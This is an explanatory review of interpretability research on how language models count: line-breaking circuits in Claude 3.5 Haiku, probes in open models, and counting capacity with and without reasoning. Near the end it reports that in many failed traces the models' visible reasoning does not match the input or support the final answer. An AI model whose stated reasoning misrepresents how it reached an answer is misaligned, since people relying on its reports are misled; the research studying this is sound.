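Replacing only the six dimensions that represent the count was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Replacing the two dimensions that represent the remaining distance also controlled the newline. Removing and replacing the information both had the predicted effects, which is strong evidence that Haiku uses it.

The early count is not very precise. Gurnee and colleagues trained a second kind of probe to choose among the 150 possible counts, and its typical (root mean square) error after the second layer was 5 characters. In the example, "aluminum" is only 2 characters too long, so a 5-character error in the wrong direction would keep it on the line. The representation becomes more precise over the next layers, which may be why Haiku places newlines better than this early estimate would allow.

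Gurnee and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@". In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, this string marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the newline and the inserted string, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline.

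The researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few sequences, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", had a large effect, and nearly all of these occur in code or as separators. The more a sequence drew the counting heads' attention away from the newline, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. The effect also appeared when Haiku was asked directly which of two lines is shorter. Haiku counts well in ordinary prose, but it uses cues learned in training to determine where to start counting, and those cues can appear where they don't apply.

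### How several earlier lines become one limit

The limit is the least understood part of the circuit. Each newline token holds the width of its own line, and these widths vary because words rarely fill a line exactly. The first two lines of the example have 49 and 47 characters. Haiku might use the largest width so far, which would be 49, or an average weighted toward recent lines, which would be about 48. With 42 characters used, the remaining distance would be 7 or about 6 instead of the true 8. "Aluminum" would be too long in every case, so the example cannot show which method Haiku uses, and Gurnee and colleagues left the question open. They also did not study how Haiku handles documents whose width changes, or cases with several plausible next words of different lengths.

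A related experiment at least shows where another model stores an inferred limit. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, texts with two random strings of equal length. The model predicted that a third string would end at the same length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the closing delimiters with those from a text with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing delimiter thus has the same role as the newline in Haiku. Because the experiment replaced the activations at both delimiters at once, it does not show how the model combines several examples.

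Dunefsky and colleagues had first found these heads in a different task, in which the model writes a sentence that has a given number of words and ends in a given word. Three heads in the same layer read the requested length. One is most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. When the same heads process the random strings, their queries and keys lie on similar curves, which are best aligned around the point where the position equals the target length. The curves also show the same ringing as in Haiku. The alignment is shifted for one of the three heads, so that head responds earlier.

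Dunefsky and colleagues looked for other uses of these heads by searching a large collection of text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. These places included the last words of tweets, the ends of DNA sequences and the edges of table cells. The researchers picked these cases by hand and did not intervene on them, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments on sentences and strings. Still, the circuit does not seem to be specific to line breaks or to one company's model.

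### Line breaking in open models

Anthropic does not release the parameters of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on the same model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the count in models whose parameters are public. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged. They then found the layer where a linear probe predicted the count most accurately.

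| Model | Newlines predicted (%) | Best layer for the probe | R² of the probe | Variance in three dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1 (range for Gemma-3 models) | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7 (range for GPT-2 models) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8 |

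Model size does not explain these differences. The largest GPT-2 model found fewer than a fifth of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m found almost two thirds. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matters more, in particular how much wrapped text it contains.

A model may not break lines correctly even when a probe can read its count. The probe works about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many newlines. The smaller one may fail to compare the count with the limit or to predict the next word. A linear probe works poorly on Gemma-3-4B, even though its model family breaks lines well. Gemma-3-4B may represent the count in a form that a linear probe can't read well.

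The open models also have curves along which the count increases, and in the better ones sparse-autoencoder features tile these curves, as they do in Haiku. But Haiku's count is accurate after two layers, whereas the best layer in the open models was never among the first two. Three dimensions were enough to capture most of the variance in nearly all the open models, compared with six in Haiku.

These may be real differences between the models, but the set-up could also contribute. Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths, while Sinii and Balagansky used only one. If every line has a limit of 150, the distance to the boundary is always 150 minus the count, so a probe for one also reads the other. The probe may therefore have worked best at a layer where the network already represents that distance.

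The team at T-Tech, where Sinii and Balagansky work, found that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. That is close to the width of the text, and the team tested only one width, so they could not tell whether the period is a property of the models or of the range of counts they measured.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, and ablated the curve's three main directions at layer 5 to test whether the model depends on it. At a width of 150 characters, the average error in placing the newline rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions made no difference. But when they instead used probes trained to read the count and its position on a helix to choose the three dimensions, removing them had little effect at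 widths up to 150. Two descriptions of what seems to be the same curve thus led to different conclusions about whether the model depends on it.

Todd and colleagues also tried to improve the model's line breaking by correcting the curve. They added a small set of parameters and trained them to bring the internal count closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct newlines. Over widths up to 300 characters, this reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the newlines reduced it to 4.6. The large improvement from training only the internal count is good evidence that the count affects line breaking.

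The evidence for the helical shape is weaker. Training the model so that a plain linear probe's reading matched the count reduced the error to 7.9, nearly as much as training with the helix did. When Todd and colleagues copied only the corrected helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The training must therefore have improved something outside those three dimensions as well. Beyond 150 characters, the helix fits poorly even in the retrained model, because the curve does not make a second turn in the dimensions the researchers chose.

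Not every ordered quantity has this geometry. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of written numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three directions, while the size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order. Attention heads in Qwen3-4B rearranged the indentation averages far more than those in the Gemma models did, although probes predicted indentation about equally well in all three models.

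In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for bracket depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and only depth 0 stood apart, so the direction may mainly distinguish "no open bracket" from "some open brackets". Bassi and Tomar say the geometry is simple because depth can be computed from the bracket token itself, but the same bracket can occur at any depth. Their interventions measured the effect on the probes' accuracy, so they do not show whether the models use these representations when generating text.

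### Counts of characters and written numbers

Language models also represent written numbers on helices. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found this in three mid-sized models. They propose that the models add a and b by combining the rotations for the two numbers, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The boundary heads use a related method, in which rotation gives a difference.

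Llama-3.1-8B uses longer periods for the character count than for arithmetic, though. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), on which Todd and colleagues build, found that the model adds months by using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic. On the circle with period 10, 42 and 52 occupy the same point because they have the same last digit. In the character count, 42 lies close to 43 and far from 52. Each arrangement suits its task, because a sum must be exact, but an error of one character may not change whether a word fits. For example, "aluminum" doesn't fit whether the line has 42 characters or 43.

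Written digits also influence how models treat numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The ratings reflected both the numerical distance between the numbers and how many digits must change to turn one into the other. A line's character count comes from the lengths of its tokens and has no written digits that a model could confuse, and Haiku can use it to place a newline without writing the number 42.

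## Why does a model give the wrong number when the right one is inside it?

Small models can fail to write the correct number in digits when a user asks how many items a list contains, even if the list is short. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five models the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asked how many times it appeared. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Only the two larger Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answered 10. Yet a linear probe could recover the true count from the activations of all five models.

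Other studies from 2026 found the same combination, and several conclude that the network counts correctly but a later step makes the answer wrong. For that conclusion to be right, information about the count has to be present, the network has to compute a count rather than something that rises with it, and a later step has to suppress that count. A probe can show only that the information is present.

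### Default wrong answers

Llama-3.2-1B's answer of 8 is a default wrong answer, a number that a model gives for a range of true counts. The model also answered 8 for 9, 11, 12 and 15 apples. It gave the same answer for ten repetitions of "cat", "the" or "X", but it was right about ten 1s, ten 0s and ten different words. Llama-3.2-3B counted the apples correctly when commas separated them. With spaces instead, its answer varied between 8, 10 and 14 when Venkatesh reworded the question.

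Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, tested seven larger models on 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The items were common English words, rare words, words from other languages or random strings. On common words, Qwen2.5-32B did far better when the number of items was even:

| Items in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
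| Correct answers from the model (%) | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Correct readings from a linear probe (%) | 93 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 93 |

For 11 words the model usually answered 12, and for 15 it tended to answer 14. Gemma 2-27B also replaced odd numbers with nearby even ones, but a smaller Gemma model did not, so model family alone does not explain the pattern. OLMo 2-32B tended to answer with a few mid-sized numbers. When Llama 3.1-70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low.

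Training affects these preferences, though nobody has found the data responsible. Before instruction tuning, Qwen2.5-32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 and 14 common words than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points.

### Tokenization

Researchers have often blamed counting errors on tokenization. A tokenizer may split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model does not receive the three r's as separate symbols. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains that the model would have to know which letters each token contains. This is possible in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a vocabulary is finite, so a network could store the number of r's in every token and add up the numbers for the tokens in a word, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

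Models seem to store some information about letter counts. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read how often a letter occurs in a token. In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were over 90 per cent accurate on tokens they had not been trained on. But most of the models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, did little better than guessing when asked whether a letter occurs one, two or three times in a word. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, and the Llama base models spread their answers about evenly.

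*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 letters and found that the number of tokens hardly mattered for counting letters. Its correlation with accuracy was only −0.048, compared with −0.209 for word length and −0.307 for the true count. Tokenization mattered more when the models had to say where in a word a letter first occurs. Accuracy on that task fell as the token containing the letter got longer, with a correlation of −0.230.

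However, the models received every word in this test as tokens, so the correlations do not show how well they would count without tokens. *See the Text* (2025) gave a small model the text as an image instead, and letter-counting accuracy rose only from 58.0 to 63.8 per cent. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect, as models given ordinary tokens produced no meaningful counts. But even in the paper's other formats, models counted rare letters 3 to 14 percentage points more accurately than common ones, which tokenization does not explain. Tokenization is probably only one cause of letter-counting errors.

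It explains even less about lists. Each "apple" in Venkatesh's lists is a single token. In Ait Hou and colleagues' experiment, random strings used about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet all seven models counted the strings better, by 7 to 24 percentage points. The strings also differ more from one another than common words do, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The comparison therefore shows only that extra tokens do not by themselves make a list harder to count.

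Ait Hou and colleagues also put one two-word item, such as "new york", into each list to see whether Qwen2.5-32B counts items or words. When the number of items was even, the model gave the number of items 65 to 78 per cent of the time and the number of words at most 12.5 per cent of the time. With 11 items, it answered 12 85 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the model's preference for even numbers, but 12 is also the number of words, so we can't tell from lists with an odd number of items whether the model preferred an even number or counted words.

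### Diluted attention

As a list gets longer, each item receives a smaller share of the attention. If this dilution caused the errors, accuracy should fall steadily with length. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy instead rises from 5 per cent on 11 words to 75 per cent on 12. Dilution may still play a part in Llama 3.1-70B, whose accuracy on common words falls from 100 per cent on three words to 75 per cent on eight and to zero from 11 onwards.

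Venkatesh tested a different idea, that attention collapses onto a few of the repeated words. He measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher the more evenly they are spread. Ten equal weights would give an entropy of about 2.3, and the five models had values between 2.04 and 2.17 on the apples, so attention did not collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which failed, and Qwen2.5-3B, which succeeded, had almost identical entropy. But dilution would also spread attention evenly over the list, so these measurements are not evidence against dilution.

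### Is the probe reading a count or a position?

Venkatesh trained his probes on 13 prompts per model, one for each number of apples from 3 to 15. In Llama-3.2-1B the probe predicted the count with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer onwards. But each additional apple moves the last token one place to the right, and nothing else in the prompt changes. Count and position therefore differ only by a constant, and a probe trained on these prompts cannot distinguish them. A transformer can easily compute position, for example from the share of attention that goes to the start marker.

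Two of Venkatesh's other results fit this reading. At the last layer, the probe was less accurate in the two models that counted correctly (R² of 0.86 and 0.84) than in Llama-3.2-1B, which did not. When Venkatesh replaced one of the ten apples with a banana, Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10. Its correct answer for ten apples may therefore have come from the length of the list.

The probes that Ait Hou and colleagues trained have the same weakness. They used 520 lists of common words and read the last layer at the position where the answer begins. When a model answered wrongly, the probe recovered the true count in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent after the researchers shuffled the labels. This comparison shows that the probe was not merely finding patterns in noise, but it could still have been reading the answer's position rather than the count. In the published examples,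 each common word is one token, so the answer's position tracks the number of words. Random strings would break this link, since 11 of them take up 49 tokens in one example, but the researchers' result comes only from common words.

These probes also failed outside their training range. After training on lists of up to 10 words, the probe for Qwen2.5-32B predicted about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15 words. When training left out only one length between 11 and 14, the probe got more than 70 per cent of the lists of that length right. The network therefore does not represent the count along one straight direction that continues indefinitely. A curve like the count manifold in Claude 3.5 Haiku could produce this result, whether the curve represents count or position.

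Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, separated count from position more carefully. His prompts were passages that mention cats among other animals. He independently varied the number of cats, the number of other animals, the length of the passage and the spacing of the cats, so the last token's position did not reveal the count. A linear probe on that token's activations at an early layer of Qwen3-8B still predicted the count with an R² of 0.993. This is good evidence that information about the number of cats is present, but weaker evidence that the network has computed the number. If the activations recorded only whether each part of the passage contains a cat, the probe could add up these records itself.

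Datta and colleagues avoided the problem of identical lists by using words. In most layers, their probes were more than 80 per cent accurate at reading, from a word's last token, how many times a letter occurs in the word. At the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80 per cent, so some of the information appears to get lost before that point. The researchers did not compare their probes with probes trained on random labels, arguing correctly that memorization could not help on words absent from training. But the probes may have used word length, because longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

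Removing one cue that a probe could use in place of the count can introduce another. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tests models that watch videos and count repeated movements. On clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best general-purpose model came within one of the true count only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a program designed for counting. Probes on the final layer of the strongest general-purpose models recovered the count much more accurately than the models' answers did. More repetitions take longer in real videos, so a probe could be using duration. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore also generated clips that all last four seconds, and the gap between probe and answer remained. But in clips of equal length, more repetitions mean a faster rate. Twenty flashes in four seconds are five per second, and a probe could use that rate instead of the count.

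Even a genuine count may have no influence on the answer. Huang and Chang trained an image transformer to count shapes, and it was correct on every test image. In its last layers, a probe could read the total from the positions of individual shapes with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying activations at those positions from another image no longer changed the answer. The total could also be read in the middle layers at the position from which the model makes its prediction, well before the layers where copying activations at that position affected the answer. A network that makes no mistakes can therefore contain a correct count that it does not use, so finding a correct count in a model that gives a wrong answer does not mean that the answer should have come from that count.

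### Does a later step suppress the right answer?

Venkatesh traced the wrong answers with the logit lens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP in layer 14 replaced one wrong number with another when the list had ten apples. The leading number was 12 before the MLP and 8 after it. Venkatesh describes this as the MLP overwriting a correct count, but 12 was also the leading number before this MLP when the list had 8, 9, 12 or 15 apples. With ten apples, the right answer was among the five most likely tokens.

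Ablation confirms that this MLP affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the MLP hides a correct one. When the MLP's output was set to zero, the model answered 7 for 8 apples, which it had previously counted correctly. It still answered 8 for 9, 10 and 11 apples, and it answered 16 for 12 and 15.

The case for suppression is stronger in Llama-3.2-3B. Venkatesh replaced the output of the MLP in layer 26 with its average over lists of different words. For 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Each answer is within one of the true count, so something close to the count reaches the late layers in a form the model can turn into digits. Setting the MLP's output to zero worked less well and left the answer at 14 for 10, 12 and 15 apples.

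Datta and colleagues measured suppression as the gap between the probability of the model's final answer and that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by a further 8. But the analysis included only cases in which the model was wrong. The wrong answer always ends ahead in these cases, so the gap must open somewhere, even if the right answer never led. Patching gave some independent support for suppression. When the researchers copied one last-layer head's activation from a prompt with the correct answer into a corrupted prompt, the preference for the correct answer fell by 10 to 15 per cent of the difference between the two prompts.

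In a sample of failures from two Qwen models and Gemma 2-27B, Ait Hou and colleagues found that the middle layers favoured the correct digit and the late layers favoured the wrong one. Qwen writes 11 as two separate digits, so the researchers supplied the first 1 and followed the second digit through the layers. For one list of 11 words, Qwen2.5-32B's final probabilities for the second digit were 0.885 for 2 and 0.111 for 1, the correct digit.

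Garcia proposes that no step has to suppress the count, because the network represents it in a direction that the output cannot read. The logit of a digit k is the dot product of the final vector h with the digit's row in the unembedding matrix, uₖ. If a higher count adds a vector w to h, the logit becomes

uₖ · (h + w) = uₖ · h + uₖ · w.

When w is at right angles to uₖ, the last term is zero and the count has no direct effect on that digit. Garcia found that the cosine similarity between the probe's count direction and the digit rows in Qwen3-8B was at most 0.032 in any layer. Random directions averaged 0.013, while a probe for the token the model was about to write reached 0.115.

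Misalignment alone cannot explain the failures, because it also occurs where the model counts well. On questions in more natural language, Qwen3-8B gave the right number 88.7 per cent of the time, yet the average similarity was just as low, at 0.015. The model's low score on the original passages, 13.7 per cent, should also be interpreted with caution, because Garcia obtained it by taking the most likely of the nine digits immediately after the prompt. The most likely next token was not a digit for any of the 600 test prompts, and in a test where the model could continue freely, it began writing out reasoning about the question.

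The count signal may weaken in longer sequences. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that higher counts are harder to read at the last layer in all six models tested.

### What the repairs achieved

If a faulty late step hides a correct count, correcting that step should restore the right answers without making others wrong. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this by multiplying the output of a single late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its contribution at half strength. The change fixed six of the eight Qwen2.5-32B mistakes they first tried. They then took all 102 of the model's mistakes on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words, used half of them to choose the best layer and tested the change on the other half, where it fixed only about 20 per cent. The same procedure fixed 25 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2-27B, although Gemma makes the same kind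 of mistake. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

Steering was somewhat more effective. The researchers added the difference between the average activations for the true count and those for the model's wrong answer. At best, this fixed 33 per cent of the mistakes on lists of odd length in Qwen2.5-32B, 43 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 28 per cent in Gemma 2-27B. But accuracy on even counts fell. In Gemma, accuracy on a sample of lists that the model had originally counted correctly dropped from 100 to 35 per cent. The intervention seems to have shifted the model's preference between numbers more than it uncovered a reliable count.

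Garcia retrained only the nine rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to the digits 1 to 9. When the model could choose only among these digits, accuracy on the passages rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent. When it could write freely, accuracy was zero, because other tokens still ranked higher. Forcing the model to output the number the probe decoded gave 98.7 per cent, but this measures the probe's accuracy and provides little evidence about the model's own computation.

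He had more success with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. With LoRA applied to the queries and values of the attention heads, the model scored 83.1 per cent in free writing on a mixture of tasks; the unmodified model had scored 7.2 per cent on the passages. But such training can teach a model to count differently or to answer directly, so its success does not identify the original fault. In a separate comparison on the passages, better alignment with the output did not go with better counting. Training the queries and values made the correct digit the ninth most likely token in the logit lens and gave 63.5 per cent accuracy, while training the MLPs left the correct digit in 3,384th place but gave 96 per cent.

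The most reliable fix required no change to the network. When Ait Hou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B to enumerate the items before giving the total, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent.

There is good evidence, above all from Garcia's passages, that models contain count information even when they answer wrongly. None of these studies establishes that the models compute the count and would use it if a later step did not interfere. A stronger test would be to swap the internal count between two prompts of the same length and check that the answer changes to match, much as Gurnee and colleagues moved the newline by changing the count in Haiku. Suppression has good support in Llama-3.2-3B and some in the Qwen models, but in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the supposed cause never produced a correct answer.

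## How far can language models count, and does working step by step help?

Researchers have decoded correct counts from models that gave wrong answers, but mostly for lists of 15 items or fewer. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested longer sequences by giving 126 language model variants strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asking for the number of a's. The models had no tools, so they could not count by running a program.

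### The length at which counting fails

Dai and Fan call the limit stable counting capacity. They find it with an adaptive ladder, a series of tests that moves to longer strings as long as the model passes. At each length L, the model receives 16 strings whose true counts x are random numbers between 0.8L and 1.2L. If the model answers x̂, its error is

E(L) = (1/16) · Σ |x̂ − x| / L,

and it passes if E(L) is below 0.05. The ladder starts at L = 32, where the true counts range from 26 to 38 and the answers may be off by up to 1.6 on average. L then doubles until the model fails, and further tests narrow down the limit between the longest length passed and the shortest one failed. Thirty of the 126 variants failed at the first length.

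A model cannot pass by always answering L, because that answer is off by about 10 per cent on average. In a supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, Dai and Fan put the chance of passing with a fixed guess at about 0.025 per cent. But the ladder does not require exact answers, although they describe it as a test of exact counting. At L = 2,176, the highest capacity they report, a model could be off by 108 on average and still pass, so a good estimate of the string's length would be enough.

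Dai and Fan later revised the paper as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* and accepted only exact answers. They tested each length in turn, starting from 1, and defined capacity as the length up to which a model is right more often than not. They measured 205 models, many both with and without reasoning, meaning text the model writes before its answer. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The table gives capacities for some leading models, shown as a range where they differed with reasoning on and off.

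| Model | Capacity on the ladder | Capacity with exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580–627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618–622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 174–208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 352 | 518 |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 101 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tested | 317 |
| Grok 4.6 | not tested | 226 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 132–179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 94–96 |
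| Kimi K3 | not tested | 51–54 |

The ladder is usually more lenient, but a model fails a test of 16 strings if a single answer is off by 0.8L. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on the ladder.

Newer models do not always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, but its successor, Opus 4.7, reached about 157. The median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew about eightyfold.

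Counting fails abruptly. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80 per cent of the time up to 313 items and at most 20 per cent of the time by 345. Beyond their limits, models often guess round numbers. In the first version of the study, 500 was the most frequent guess, even when the true count was far from it. The revised paper describes a second kind of error, in which the answer is off by a fixed amount. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, so the last two digits were still correct. It made the same mistake when it wrote the number in words.

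The limit also depends on what the string looks like. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 with section signs (§). Across the 16 models and 11 kinds of string that Dai and Fan tested, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the kind of string accounted for 6 per cent.

### What remains of the count

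Dai and Fan looked for a representation of the count inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model that makes its first mistake at 27 items and then tends to answer 60 or 100. They used strings that the model had counted correctly to find a direction in its activations, at the last token before the answer, along which the count increases linearly. Beyond the model's counting limit, readings along this direction no longer followed the count, and Dai and Fan concluded that the model had lost the count.

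However, they fitted the direction only to successful runs, so they had to extrapolate from the point where the model began to fail. As with the probes that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on short lists, the readings could fail even if the count is still present, because it lies along a curve.

Dai and Fan then used patching to find out where the count affects the answer. They gave the model 10 items and replaced its activations with those from strings of 1 to 26 items, stretched or compressed to fit 10 positions. Replacing the activations at all the items had the most effect around layer 31 of 62, while replacing only those at the last token before the answer worked after about layer 50. The model seems to build up the count across the items and move it to the final token in later layers.

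They also tried to repair failed counts. In 40 trials, they moved the final token's activations along the count direction to the value that the straight line predicts for the true count. This did not reliably restore the right answer.

The failed repair is weak evidence that the count was lost, because the direction may not control the answer. For the revised paper, Dai and Fan made the same kind of change in six open models, and it had almost no effect on the answer, even at lengths the models count correctly. But shifting the count at every item position in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit the count was shifted.

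Another experiment gives stronger evidence that models use a running count. Dai and Fan replaced the activations at the last 8 to 12 items with those from a string of a different length, then added more items. Suppose the original string has 12 items and the other has 20. After 5 more items, a model that relies on the replaced activations would answer 25 instead of 17. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the predicted number in 10 of 13 cases. Two other models did so in fewer than half.

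*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea of a running count. The researchers found that individual tokens carry information about the count up to their position, and they could extract this information and transfer it to other contexts.

Past the limit, models still carry a weaker signal of the count. In five of the six open models in the revised paper, readings from an early layer still rose by 0.3 to 0.5 for each additional item, though no layer gave the exact number reliably. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found a similar signal in two models with about 30 billion parameters. A linear probe could recover the count even when the model's answer was wrong, but the average activations for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring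 small counts.

This crowding can explain why counts stay intact in short lists but seem to be lost in long ones. In a list of 11 words, the activations for 11 and 12 are still distinct, so a wrong answer may come from a later step. In a list of several hundred items, the activations for neighbouring numbers are too similar to separate, but a probe can still recover the approximate count.

### Finding items one at a time

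Written reasoning can change how a model counts. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short records, each giving a score for a city, in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. They asked 12 models, or pairs of related models, how many records there were, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100 per cent for 3 records to 30 per cent for 10 and zero for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy across all counts and passage lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

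A model that answers immediately has to collect all the records at once, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. They score each attention head for it by

B = M · exp(H) / N.

M is the share of the head's attention that falls on records, N is the number of records, and exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to, where H is the entropy of how the head divides this attention among them. If a head divides half of its attention evenly among 10 records, exp(H) is 10 and B is 0.5. If it gives that half to only one of the 10, exp(H) is 1 and B is 0.05. Disabling the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B changed its answer by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true count, compared with 4 per cent for random heads in the same layers.

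When reasoning, the model lists the records one by one. Before it writes each item, certain attention heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage. Shan and colleagues call this targeted retrieval. Disabling these heads in Qwen3-8B raised the failure rate for the next item by 60 percentage points, while disabling random heads raised it by 10.

The activations also distinguish successive items much more clearly in the written list. With 10 records, Shan and colleagues matched each activation to the nearest of the average activations for positions 1 to 10. This identified the right position 98 per cent of the time in the written list, but only 46 per cent of the time at the records when the model answered without reasoning.

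The researchers used lists without numbers to test whether the model also updates an internal counter. They replaced the activations at one item, such as the fifth, with those from the next item. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen3-8B then continued as if it had already listed the later item and skipped a record. But the copied activations also contain information about the city, so the model may have used that to find its place in the list instead of using a count.

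Qwen3-8B relied on its written list to give the total. Erasing the activations at the records in the passage left its accuracy at 97 per cent, while erasing those at the list reduced it to 1 per cent.

Listing items one by one allows small errors to add up. If a model misses each item with probability γ, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all N is

(1 − γ)ᴺ.

With a miss rate of 2 per cent, the chance of counting 20 items correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. With a miss rate of 5 per cent, it falls to 36 per cent. Longer passages make each record harder to find. With reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B always counted 5 records correctly in 1,000 tokens, but only 43 per cent of the time in 20,000. By the formula, that corresponds to a miss rate of about 15 per cent per record. The formula is an approximation, since missing one record and counting another twice would still give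 the right total.

Models can learn both methods from ordinary next-token training. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to count certain characters in scrambled passages of Shakespeare. The model that learned to write out each occurrence as well as the total reached 95 per cent accuracy, while the model that learned to give only the total reached 21 per cent.

### Why reasoning adds little for identical symbols

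The revised paper by Dai and Fan compares 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning.

The apparent conflict with Shan and colleagues' results comes from a difference in the tasks. Their records name cities, so a model can write down a name, find it again in the passage and look for the next one. The a's in a row are all identical, so nothing in the text links a written "57" to the fifty-seventh a.

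Dai and Fan tested this explanation with long tasks that do provide landmarks. Claude Sonnet 5, which counts to about 89, followed chains of almost 300 links, where each word points to another. It also kept a running total through 320 written additions and subtractions, the largest number they tried.

Models' written reasoning about identical symbols often doesn't match the input or support the final answer. Dai and Fan read 697 traces that ended in a wrong answer, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In 247 traces, the model counted its own copy of the string, which had drifted from the original, run past its end or stopped at a round number. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so these traces may not reflect everything the model did.

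Distinct items are not always easier to count. When Dai and Fan scattered the target among other items, six open models that answered immediately were right only 10 to 48 per cent of the time, at counts they handled well in uniform strings. Distinct items seem to help mainly when the model can go through them one at a time.

Models also varied widely around the median. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.2's capacity from 12 to at least 70, but lowered Gemma 4 26B's by 40 per cent because Gemma kept recounting until it ran out of tokens.

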